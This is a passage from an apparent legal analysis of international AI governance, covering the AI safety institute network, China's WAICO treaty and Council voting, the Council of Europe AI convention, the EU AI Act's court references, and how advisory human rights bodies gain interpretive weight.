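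Members do not have equal influence either. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what every member did in the three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Kenya, the only African member, wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent tests, but Singapore ran the tasks and scored the results with its own tools. Neither Kenya nor Canada is recorded as having run a model in any of the exercises.

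This matters for interpretation because Kenya could add examples of fraud but had little control over what counted as failing them. The AI judges were also least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the records do not show whether the division of work caused this, or whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Wealth does not fully explain the pattern, since Canada is a rich country. Still, if a treaty adopted the Network's methods, the legality of models in Kenya could depend on a test that its government had helped to write but could not run.

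The Network also depends on each member's domestic politics. The American institute helped lead the pilot in 2024 but missed the third exercise, after a change of government. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published since July 2025. The members have continued to meet and write guidance, but any of them can stop contributing without breaking a rule. A treaty that relied on the Network's tests would need to provide for years when no member runs them.

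### The scientists' proposal

The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), published two months before the Network's launch, proposes a stronger body that would still rely on national authorities. It came from a meeting in Venice of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together researchers from China, North America, Europe and elsewhere. According to the IDAIS website, the signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor.

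Under this proposal, a developer would have to give its national authority a detailed case that a powerful model was safe and would not cross agreed red lines. An international body would bring those authorities together and ensure that every state adopted a "minimal set of effective safety preparedness measures". These would include registering models, disclosing information about them, and setting tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a response. The body could later set standards and check how states applied them. States could enforce the system by making access to their markets depend on compliance.

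As with the proposal to certify national regulators, the body would interpret the universal floor whenever it judged whether a country's measures were "effective". The scientists also want states to recognize one another's safety systems. If Japan accepted a model that France had approved, it would accept France's reading of the red lines for that model. The statement does not explain what would happen if Japan thought that reading was too lax. Japan could presumably close its market to the model, and each large economy would then have some power to impose its own interpretation.

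The Network already brings together many of the right experts, and Chinese scientists such as Yao have endorsed a plan that would include their country. But the plan depends on national authorities that can refuse a developer permission, and most of the Network's members can only ask for cooperation. Governments would have to pass laws giving their institutes, or the regulators those institutes advise, the power to act on test results. Each country could do this without waiting for a treaty.

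In the test dispute, the Network's members could agree on how to measure the time State A's engineers need to stop the grid model, but they could not decide whether stopping it after it has acted counts as human control. If the treaty required states to use the Network's method, though, and that method counted only interventions made before the model acts, State B would win.

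## The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Unlike the Network of national institutes, which has no treaty and does not include China, WAICO would have a founding treaty, a budget and voting rules. The treaty describes what the organization is for and how it works, but it seems to set no limits on AI that a member could violate.

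### Signatures and ratifications

Representatives of 29 states, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more states, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on July 30 and 31. On November 9, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the organization had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua.

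Three states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature did so on November 6. On November 18 the Russian government published its decision to accept the agreement and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian news site Vesti. No other state appears to have approved it yet, so it is probably not in force. Chinese officials already call the signatories founding members, but no Council can make decisions until a third state ratifies.

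### How the Council would vote

The fullest legal analysis of the agreement is by Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. He describes two organs, a Secretariat and a Council, which makes the decisions. The Council can make decisions in a plenary session only if two thirds of all member states attend. The members first look for consensus. If they cannot reach it "after every effort has been exhausted", two thirds of those present and voting can adopt a decision.

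With 29 members, the quorum would be 20. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would then be enough to carry a decision, but two thirds of 20 is slightly more than 13, so a decision would need 14 votes if everyone present voted. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26 and a decision would need 18 votes. Fewer than half of the members could therefore outvote the other eight present. Magliveras mentions no veto or weighted voting, so China could be one of the eight.

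Magliveras also warns that very few states could make decisions in the first months. If only three states had ratified, two would form a quorum, and he writes that a single vote in favor could carry a decision. That is possible only if the other state abstains, because one vote out of two falls short of the required two thirds. But he is right that the early members could adopt rules of procedure and a budget before most signatories had a vote.

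### Disputes about the founding agreement

The Council will have to interpret its own founding text from the start. A state that expects to lose a vote could argue that the others have not yet exhausted every effort to reach consensus. The agreement also limits WAICO's functions to civilian AI, a boundary as unclear as the one in the UN panel's mandate.

Membership could cause a more bitter dispute. The agreement opens WAICO to all states, but the Council approves applications. If Kosovo applied, Serbia would object that Kosovo is not a state. Malaysia, which also signed the agreement in July, recognizes Kosovo. The Council would imply a view of what "state" means whether it approved or rejected the application.

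The Court was discussing the UN in *Certain Expenses*, but lawyers would probably apply its reasoning to WAICO and conclude that the Council can judge its own powers at first. If every member agreed on what a clause meant, their decision could also count as a subsequent agreement. A two-thirds vote to admit Kosovo over Serbia's objection could not count as one, even if the admission was valid.

An outvoted member's options are less clear. Magliveras describes no clause on interpretation or disputes, but he does not discuss Articles 11 to 14, which fall between the rules on membership and those on entry into force. Founding treaties often deal with disputes and amendments there, so one of these articles might send disagreements to negotiation, to arbitrators or back to the Council. In any case, a member that cannot accept the Council's interpretation may leave after giving at least a year's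 notice and paying what it owes.

### Does the agreement limit AI?

The Council's authority over the founding agreement would not extend to AI itself. As Magliveras summarizes Article 2, WAICO's purposes are to develop AI with a human-centric approach, expand cooperation, widen access to the technology, and address its risks together. Article 3 adds functions such as matching members that need technology with members that can supply it. These purposes and functions do not specify which models a government must prohibit or how closely people must supervise them.

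One of WAICO's functions under Article 3 is to "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might also produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. But an international organization needs its members' consent to make law for them, and founding texts that grant this power usually do so explicitly. The constitution of the World Health Organization, for example, lets its assembly adopt regulations on preventing the spread of disease, which bind every member that does not opt out in time. Magliveras describes no similar provision for WAICO, and states can coordinate their rules without letting a Council write them.

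The argument that WAICO has an implied power to legislate is weak. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1949 that international organizations have implied powers as well as express ones, when it held that the UN could claim compensation for injuries to its staff although the Charter did not mention such claims. But the Court implied only powers that the UN needed to perform its duties, and WAICO can train officials, share good practice and recommend standards without binding anyone.

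Chinese statements also suggest that the founders did not intend WAICO to have one. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, reported in July that WAICO was a platform for exchange and cooperation and would not place unnecessary constraints on members' development of AI. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some constraints, since a government could consider a ban on AI-designed pathogens necessary. Still, this assurance is hard to reconcile with a Council that could impose such a ban on a member that voted against it.

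If members later adopted a common limit, the founding agreement might favor a narrow reading of it. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the organization respects national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". A government could cite those principles to claim more local discretion. Another member could answer that the purpose of safe and trustworthy AI would mean little if each state decided for itself what was safe.

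The emphasis of China's plans has also changed. When China proposed the organization in 2025, the diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, CCTV's list of the organization's priorities started with training, joint research and access to technology, followed by industrial cooperation and support for the UN. The organization's work on governance rules could still produce guidelines for the Council to interpret, but they would be voluntary unless a treaty or national law incorporated them by reference.

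### What members hope to gain

WAICO's supporters emphasize that developing countries get a vote. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," António Guterres told the conference that opened in Shanghai the day after the signing, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology. A commentary in the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily complains that developing countries are badly underrepresented in AI governance. This is a fair criticism of the Network, which stopped at ten members, only one of them African. Thirteen African states had signed WAICO's agreement by the end of July.

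Many of these governments probably care more about technology than about treaty law. In Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), Ethiopia's technology ministry explains the decision to join mainly as a commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation. Ethiopia may gain more from trained engineers than from helping decide what "human control" means. Those engineers would also make its vote more useful, because a government without specialists has trouble judging another member's draft standard.

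The treaty basis is another advantage. The American institute could miss one of the Network's testing exercises without breaking any rule, but a WAICO member owes annual contributions and cannot leave immediately. These obligations make the organization more likely to survive a change of government in a member state. But they do not make its advice binding, and even a well-funded body can spend decades issuing recommendations that its members ignore.

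### Chinese influence and missing states

Critics worry most about China's dominance. China proposed the organization, hosts it and was the first to ratify the agreement. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure projects abroad, and asks whether WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism or to "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

The voting rules offer some protection, because China would need allies to win a contested vote, but the funding rules offer less. Magliveras writes that members will pay according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has a special class for the least developed countries. But WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organization's purposes. The Council would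 decide what counts as distortion, and members that rely on a donor's training program might be reluctant to object.

China could also gain influence without winning any votes. If Chinese experts train a country's regulators, and Chinese models come with Chinese test methods, those regulators may adopt the methods because they know them best. Supporters can answer that American companies and European laws already shape how poorer countries think about AI, and that a second source of expertise gives them a choice. CCTV reported that members remain free to cooperate with others. Kenya signed WAICO's agreement, but it also belongs to the Network and signed the September call for an international institution.

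The absence of the United States and its allies limits the organization's authority more seriously. No G7 country or EU member is among the first 37 signatories, and neither is India. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. At the UN's July dialogue, the United States warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good. The American government has rejected global governance of AI in general, so moving the headquarters out of Shanghai would probably not persuade it to join.

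The 37 countries have about 40 percent of the world's population, and China alone accounts for more than two fifths of that. SESEC cites a higher Chinese estimate of nearly half. Several signatories are large markets, but only China has developers near the AI frontier, so most members would be interpreting rules for models they import.

WAICO might also compete with the UN, although neither organization presents the other as a rival. Under Article 3, WAICO's work includes promoting convergence with the UN's own process, and Guterres attended the signing. Magliveras, however, considers the UN ineffective on AI and expects newcomers to try to usurp its role. He also asks how the UN could ignore WAICO's work if the UN's scientific panel had to draft a legal instrument. The panel is unlikely to be given that task, since its reports must be non-prescriptive.

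His argument works better for the Global Dialogue, where governments will seek "common understandings" in New York in May 2027. If WAICO's members arrived with an agreed text on human oversight, other delegations would have to respond to it. Opponents could still keep it out of the final document, but drafters often start from text that has already been proposed.

### Effects outside the membership

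WAICO's interpretation of a rule could not bind states outside it, such as the United States or France. It might contribute to customary law if enough other states followed it out of a sense of legal obligation, but 38 states are only about a fifth of the UN's members. The International Court of Justice also said in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969 that a treaty rule can quickly become custom only if the states whose interests are specially affected take part. A rule on frontier AI would specially affect the United States, which is unlikely to take part.

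A WAICO interpretation could have a smaller legal effect on a separate AI treaty. Suppose 25 of WAICO's members joined such a treaty along with 60 other states, and the 25 consistently applied its rule on human control in the way the Council had recommended. Their practice would not be a subsequent agreement, because the other 60 would not have accepted the interpretation. But the International Law Commission's conclusions allow an interpreter to consider the practice of some of the parties under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, alongside the drafting history. A tribunal could give that practice some weight, or none if the other parties had objected.

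Trade law might give WAICO's standards more force. The Network probably fails the WTO's test for an international standardizing body because it admits members by invitation. WAICO has a better argument because its membership is open, but its Council has to approve applications. In the tuna dispute, it mattered that an interested country did not receive an invitation automatically, so a WTO panel would want to know whether the Council's approval was a formality. WAICO would also need recognized activities in standardization. Even then, its standards would gain force only for goods such as robots and cars.

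Markets could make more difference than any of these legal routes. If Indonesia, Brazil and Vietnam wrote the same WAICO test into their national laws, a foreign developer would have to pass it to sell there, and might find it cheaper to build one model that passes and use it in every country. The developer would be obeying those countries' laws, and its own government would not have accepted WAICO's interpretation. But over time, engineers outside the membership could come to treat that interpretation as normal.

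In the test dispute, WAICO's Council could discuss the power grid if both states were members, but it would have no authority to interpret the treaty on human control, which would be a separate text. If the parties to that treaty gave the Council this authority under its present voting rules, State B would need two thirds of the votes cast for its reading to be adopted. State A could defeat that reading with the support of just over a third of the voting members, many of which might also want to decide for themselves how to run their grids.

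## The European AI treaty and the EU's AI law

WAICO's founding agreement seems to set no limits on AI, but two European texts do. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, adopted the Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. The European Union (EU), a separate organization, passed its AI Act a month later. A conference of governments may recommend how to interpret the convention, while a court can issue binding interpretations of the AI Act.

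### A treaty waiting for ratifications

The convention had 21 signatories by June 15, 2026, when Albania signed, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU ratified it on May 15, 2026. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no other ratification.

The convention, which researchers describe as the only binding treaty on AI, will not bind anyone to its rules until it takes effect. Article 30, in the text attached to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), requires five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three. Its own member states probably won't supply any of the three, because the proposed decision reproduced by EU Monitor provides that only the Union should become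 a party. The three would then have to come from the 15 other European signatories, which include Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

### A conference that can recommend

Article 23 lets the conference of the parties make "specific recommendations concerning the interpretation and application of this Convention". The UN scientific panel and the network of safety institutes have no such mandate. The Council of Europe (2024) explains in its commentary that the conference's recommendations are not legally binding. They are a "joint expression of opinion by the Parties", and each party should take them into account in good faith.

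A recommendation that every party supported could carry more weight because it might count as a subsequent agreement, even though it would not be legally binding. A recommendation that several parties opposed would be weaker, like the OPCW's 2021 decision on police chemicals, although committees in other fields have gained influence through recommendations alone. The convention does not specify how many votes a recommendation needs. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so a government that feared being outvoted could insist that the rules require consensus for recommendations too.

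The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes the conference when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the organization's Committee of Ministers asks. A single government cannot force a meeting, and private individuals cannot bring questions to the conference. Article 14 gives people whose rights are at stake a way to complain, but only to the authorities in their own country. If a Norwegian regulator and a Japanese one read the same article differently, the people affected could not ask an international body to decide which reading is correct.

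People in the Council's member countries can complain to the European Court of Human Rights, but the court rules on a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. It could still use the AI convention as a guide. A legal article, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the AI convention's principles can help shape human rights standards. Such rulings would not help people in Canada, Japan or the United States, which have signed the AI convention but are outside the court's jurisdiction.

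If two parties disagree about what the convention means, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement "through negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice". They may turn to the conference if both consent, but it can only advise them, so a government that is satisfied with its own reading can keep negotiating indefinitely.

The drafters could have copied a stronger clause from another Council of Europe treaty. The 1997 convention on biomedicine lets any party's government, or a committee of the parties by a two-thirds vote, ask the European Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion on the convention's meaning. But in 2021 the court turned down a request from the committee as outside the court's competence. Non-European countries also helped negotiate the AI convention, and they might have objected to a court on which they have no judges.

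### What the convention leaves to each government

Most of the convention's rules are broad. Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". Article 16 requires each party to assess whether it needs to ban uses of AI that "it considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention itself bans no particular use, so the conference has no red lines to interpret.

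Governments have even more choice in how they treat private companies. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it must address the risks, but it can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act.

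According to the Council of Europe's commentary, the other measures may include voluntary ones. A government could therefore rely on companies' promises, if that was consistent with the convention's object and purpose. The conference can discuss the effects of a declaration, and each party must report on its measures within two years of joining, but no body can rule that a declaration is inadequate. Giving countries this choice probably made it easier for those that regulate companies lightly to sign, but it also means that the minimum standard may differ between countries.

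The convention also excludes national defense, and Article 3 lets a party exempt activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Those activities must still comply with other international law, including human rights treaties. According to the commentary, the convention still covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake.

This wording does not make each government the sole judge of its own security. The WTO's main security exception covers action that a member "considers necessary", but Article 3 has no such phrase. A judge could therefore ask whether a program that scans crowds for shoplifters protects national security. But the convention does not provide for a judge, so the government's own description will usually stand.

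### How a national judge gets a binding answer

The AI Act applies directly to companies and public bodies across the EU, and national courts hear many of the disputes about it. Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets these courts ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg how to interpret the Act.

Suppose a rejected job applicant sues an employer that used AI to rank candidates, and the result depends on an unclear phrase in the Act. The judge can pause the case and ask the Court of Justice what the phrase means. The two sides, the member governments and the European Commission may submit arguments. The Court interprets the phrase, and the national judge applies it to the facts and decides who wins. The applicant can urge the judge to refer the question but cannot submit it to the Court directly.

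Lower courts may refer a question to the Court of Justice, but a court whose decisions cannot be appealed must normally do so. VATupdate's *AG Bobek's opinion on the duty of national courts of last instance* (2021) sets out the three exceptions from the CILFIT case. Such a court need not refer a question if it cannot affect the outcome, if the Court of Justice has already answered it, or if the answer is clear enough to leave no reasonable doubt. The last exception gives national judges some room to interpret the Act themselves, and a judge who is confident but wrong could use it to avoid referring a question.

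The answer binds the court that asked. Other national courts must follow it too, or refer the question again if they think the Court should reconsider. Since the 1960s the Court has held that EU law takes precedence over national law, so a judge must set aside a national rule that conflicts with EU law as the Court interprets it. The system is powerful because a government that ignores a ruling would be defying its own courts as well as a foreign one. The Commission can also sue a country that does not comply, and the Court can impose fines.

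### Two questions from Sofia

The first two references on the AI Act came from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes one from November 2024, which arose after a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on AI. The judge sent 17 questions to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. A dispute over phone bills can therefore bring a question about the AI Act before that court, whereas under the convention even a government could not get a binding answer without its opponent's consent.

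The other case is between two insurers. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists it as pending and explains that an expert witness used software with elements of AI to prepare a report for the court, then checked the results against his own knowledge. Several of the ten questions are about whether such a check is enough human oversight. The case is close to the test dispute because the expert also stepped in only after the software had produced its result.

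The judge also asks whether the expert must explain the whole algorithm. EU Law Radar points out that requiring this would make commercial software almost unusable in court, because its makers would refuse to disclose how it works. Without that requirement, the software license would determine how much anyone can explain.

Another question is whether the software counts as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI intended for use by a judicial authority or on its behalf, and an expert witness is not a judicial authority. But EU Law Radar compares the case with the Court's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court treated the agency's credit score as an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it, even though the lender formally made the decision. By the same logic, an expert's software might be high-risk if the judge relies heavily on its output. The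 comparison is reasonable, but SCHUFA concerned data protection law, and the AI Act's list depends on the software's intended use.

The Court may not reach any of these questions. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) argued in May that neither reference could yet succeed on Article 86. The Sofia judge seems to have foreseen the problem, because one question in the insurance case is whether a court may ask about rules that do not apply yet. More than two years after the Act entered into force, the Court does not appear to have interpreted any of its main provisions.

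### Guidelines and standards come first

The Act takes effect in stages, and the EU changed some of the dates in July 2026 through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original bans, including the one on live facial recognition by police |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose AI models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
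| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring (originally August 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

Companies and regulators cannot wait for the Court to rule at each stage, so others interpret the rules first. On February 4, 2025, two days after the first bans took effect, the Commission published guidelines on those bans (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #28*). The guidelines do not bind anyone outside the Commission, and a judge may reject them. Yet Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, acknowledges in *Prohibited practices* that it based its own overview on them. If other regulators do the same, the Commission's interpretation will govern most cases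 until somebody challenges it.

The Commission can also act on its interpretations. Its AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models and on many systems built on them, according to the text of the Digital Omnibus on EUR-Lex. Companies can appeal the office's fines to the EU's courts.

Technical standards have a similar role. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Delays in writing these standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The standards are voluntary and engineers write them, but the Court of Justice has the final say on what they mean, even on technical details. The Court ruled in 2016 that it can interpret them, in a case about defective rock under an Irish building.

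### Live facial recognition by police

The Act's ban on live facial recognition combines a common limit with national choice. Article 5 prohibits police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list, in public places. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions. Police may use these systems to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in serious crimes that the Act lists.

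Police may use the exceptions only after their country passes a law allowing it. Each country may allow all of these uses, some of them or none, and its rules may be stricter than the Act but not more permissive. A court or an independent authority must also approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours.

National law also affects how far the third exception reaches. According to the Act's explanation, reproduced by SpringLex, a listed crime counts only if the country concerned punishes it with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Environmental crime is on the list, so if a country raised its maximum sentence for dumping toxic waste from three years to four, its police could use live facial recognition to look for suspects, even though the Act had not changed.

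Suppose a country allows live facial recognition outside every major soccer match. Its government argues that fans often fight and that these fights endanger lives. Critics reply that the Act requires a specific and imminent threat, so police would need evidence that someone was planning violence at a particular match.

The judge or official whom the police ask for approval would consider this first. If that person agreed with the government, a fan whom the cameras identified could sue. The national court could ask the Court of Justice whether an ordinary match is enough. If the answer was no, the national court would have to set aside the law to that extent, and courts in other countries would have to read the exception in the same way. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, by the campaign group EDRi, recommends challenging national laws in court. But most people will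 never know that a camera has scanned them, so few will be able to sue.

The Commission can take the country to the Court of Justice under Article 258 of the EU treaty without waiting for a fan to act. It did this over a Hungarian law that restricted material about homosexuality and gender reassignment, which the government presented as protecting children. The Court's *Monthly Case-Law Digest April 2026* (2026) records the full Court's judgment of April 21, 2026. An EU government can defend its law by appealing to local values, but it must make that argument to judges whose decision binds it.

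The Court may also have to decide what "real-time" means. The Act has looser rules for police who search recorded video afterwards, and most of those rules do not apply until December 2027. The definition of real-time includes "limited short delays", to stop police from avoiding the ban by waiting a few minutes. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a search no longer counts as real-time once the person has probably left the area. This test is sensible at a train station, where people soon leave, but at a three-hour concert police might have to wait until the end. The Court could prefer a fixed time or a different test.

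A government might also try to avoid the ban by describing a police operation as national security, which both the Act and the convention exclude. However, the Act excludes only systems used "exclusively" for security, defense or military purposes. The Court held in 2020, in cases about phone and internet data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The Court can check how governments use the Act's exception, but the convention has no such court.

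Even within the EU, parts of the ban do not bind Denmark and Ireland, because they have opt-outs from EU cooperation on policing. For the other countries, Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reports that Irina Orssich of the AI Office said governments cannot negotiate how they implement the Act.

### Could a global body copy this?

Other regions have copied the procedure. The court of the Andean Community, a group of South American countries, gives binding answers to questions from national judges. Most of its cases concern trademarks and patents. Judges in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway can send questions about European market rules to the EFTA Court, whose answers are advisory. Since 2018, the highest courts of some European countries have been able to ask the European Court of Human Rights for advisory opinions.

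Getting national courts to obey is harder. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of several dozen Mexican prisoners. Four years later the US Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce this ruling unless Congress passed a law, and Texas executed one of the prisoners. Even inside the EU, Germany's constitutional court refused in 2020 to follow an EU Court of Justice ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases. The Commission dropped its case against Germany the next year, after the government promised to respect the primacy of EU law.

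The German dispute ended well partly because Germany had much more to lose from a break with the EU than from one unwelcome ruling. Governments would have less reason to back down under a treaty on AI alone. Such a treaty would also depend on judges willing to rule against their own governments, which judges in many countries rarely do.

An advisory version would require less of governments. The convention's preamble allows for "further instruments", so some of its parties could add a protocol that let their courts put questions to a panel of judges. The protocol would bind only the countries that joined it, whereas an amendment would need every party's acceptance. The panel's answers would not be binding, but a national judge who had asked for one would probably follow it. A person could then get an international answer through a case they started in their own country, which no AI body outside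 the EU makes possible today.

Within the EU, the Court of Justice may be able to interpret the convention without any protocol. Treaties that the EU joins become part of EU law, and the Court has interpreted them for national judges since 1974. Once the convention is in force, a Spanish court could ask the Court of Justice what "adequate" oversight means, and the answer would apply throughout the EU. That answer would not bind Japan or Norway, whose governments could urge the conference to recommend a different reading.

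In the test dispute, if both states were parties to the convention, State B could argue that "adequate" oversight means intervening before the model acts, but State A could reject even a recommendation in favour of that reading. If both states were in the EU, the grid model would probably be a high-risk system, and from December 2027 Article 14 of the AI Act will require that people can intervene in such a system or stop it. A judge in State A could then ask the Court of Justice whether intervening after the model acts is enough, and State A would have to accept the answer.

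## How advisory bodies have gained interpretive weight

The EU's member states gave a court the power to bind them, and few governments seem ready to do the same for a global AI body. A body without that power can only advise, but its advice sometimes influences what a binding rule means. In human rights law, judges treat a committee's non-binding interpretations as important evidence. In climate law, states made a scientific panel's methods mandatory.

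### The Human Rights Committee

The UN Human Rights Committee oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which took effect in 1976 and binds more than 170 states. Those states elect its 18 members, who serve as independent experts. Alston (2024) lists the Committee's four main functions: it reviews states' reports, adopts general comments, examines complaints from individuals and can hear one state's complaint against another.

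The Committee uses general comments to explain to all the parties how it understands an article of the Covenant. In its 2018 comment on the right to life, it concluded that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons unless it is clear that their use complies with that right and other international law. A UN committee has therefore already interpreted a binding treaty as limiting one use of AI, although no state has to accept its interpretation.

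The UN General Assembly's *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee about a state that has joined the Protocol, normally after trying that state's courts. The government replies in writing, and the Committee sends both sides its "views" on whether the state violated the Covenant. If the Committee finds a violation, it asks the government to report within 180 days on what it has done in response.

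Neither treaty makes these views binding. In a general comment on its own role, the UN Human Rights Committee (2009) argued that states must still cooperate with it because they have to carry out their treaties in good faith. An earlier draft went further, suggesting that the Committee's decisions, or states' acquiescence in them, could count as subsequent practice establishing the parties' agreement on what the Covenant means. The Committee dropped this claim after some governments objected, as the International Law Commission recounts in its 2018 commentary.

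### When governments accept the Committee's views

In 1991 Nicholas Toonen complained that a law in the Australian state of Tasmania made sex between men a crime. Tasmania's government argued that each community should decide moral questions for itself. The Committee answered in 1994 that such questions are not exclusively a domestic matter, and found that the law violated the right to privacy. Australia's parliament passed a law that year to protect private sexual conduct between adults, and Tasmania repealed its ban in 1997. The Committee had an advantage because the federal government had agreed with Toonen about privacy and could use the Committee's views against a reluctant state government.

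France was less willing to comply when the Committee found in 2018 that fining two women for wearing full-face veils had violated their religious freedom. France kept the ban, and could point out that the European Court of Human Rights had upheld the same law in 2014 under a different treaty, giving France wide discretion over how its citizens live together. No higher court can decide which body correctly drew the line between universal rights and local discretion.

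Other governments have disputed the Committee's authority more broadly. In 1994 the Committee claimed the power to decide whether a state's reservation to the Covenant was valid, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected. The United States also rejects the Committee's view that the Covenant can protect people outside a state's territory. Trinidad and Tobago tried to stop death-row prisoners from complaining to the Committee. When the Committee refused to apply that restriction in 1999, the country left the Optional Protocol.

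### What "great weight" means in court

The Committee's interpretations gained more legal influence through the case of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman who lived in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The authorities jailed him for 66 days in 1995 and 1996, and soon afterwards arrested him again and expelled him. Article 13 of the Covenant allows a state to expel a foreigner who is there lawfully only by a decision "reached in accordance with law".

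The International Court of Justice read this to mean that an expulsion must comply with domestic law, that the law itself must be compatible with the Covenant, and that the expulsion must not be arbitrary. The Congolese government had not followed its own law, because it had not consulted its immigration board or given proper reasons.

In *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), the International Court of Justice found support for its reading of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in the Human Rights Committee's earlier decisions. The Court said it was "in no way obliged" to follow the Committee's interpretation but should give it "great weight", because the Committee is independent and states created it specifically to supervise the Covenant. The Court also wanted international law to be clear and consistent, so that individuals would know their rights and governments their duties.

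A later case showed that this can mean little when the Court disagrees. During the 2017 crisis that led to the airspace disputes, Qatar accused the United Arab Emirates of expelling Qataris and barring them from entry. It sued under the convention against racial discrimination, which prohibits discrimination based on "national origin". The Court had to decide whether that term includes current nationality.

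The committee that supervises that convention thought it could. In a 2004 recommendation, it said that treating people differently because of their citizenship is discrimination unless the difference serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. It relied on that recommendation in 2019 when it agreed to examine Qatar's complaint about the same measures.

The International Court of Justice (2021) disagreed and dismissed Qatar's case by eleven votes to six. It reasoned that national origin is fixed at birth, while nationality can change. The convention also expressly does not apply to distinctions that states make between citizens and non-citizens. The Court said it had "carefully considered" the committee's position, but did not explain why the committee was wrong.

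The committee may have made its interpretation easy to ignore. The United Arab Emirates complained that the committee had relied on its own "constant practice" instead of applying the Vienna rules of treaty interpretation. Repeating an interpretation can show that a committee is consistent, but a judge who doubts the interpretation will want to know how it follows from the treaty.

In May 2026 the Court applied the idea of great weight to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for workers' rights. The ILO's 1948 convention on freedom of association does not mention strikes, but a committee of legal experts had suggested since 1959 that a ban on strikes might violate it, and later said plainly that the convention protects strikes. According to *O direito de greve*, employers' representatives had challenged this reading since 1989. They also denied that the experts could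 interpret ILO conventions at all, because the ILO's constitution reserves that power to the Court.

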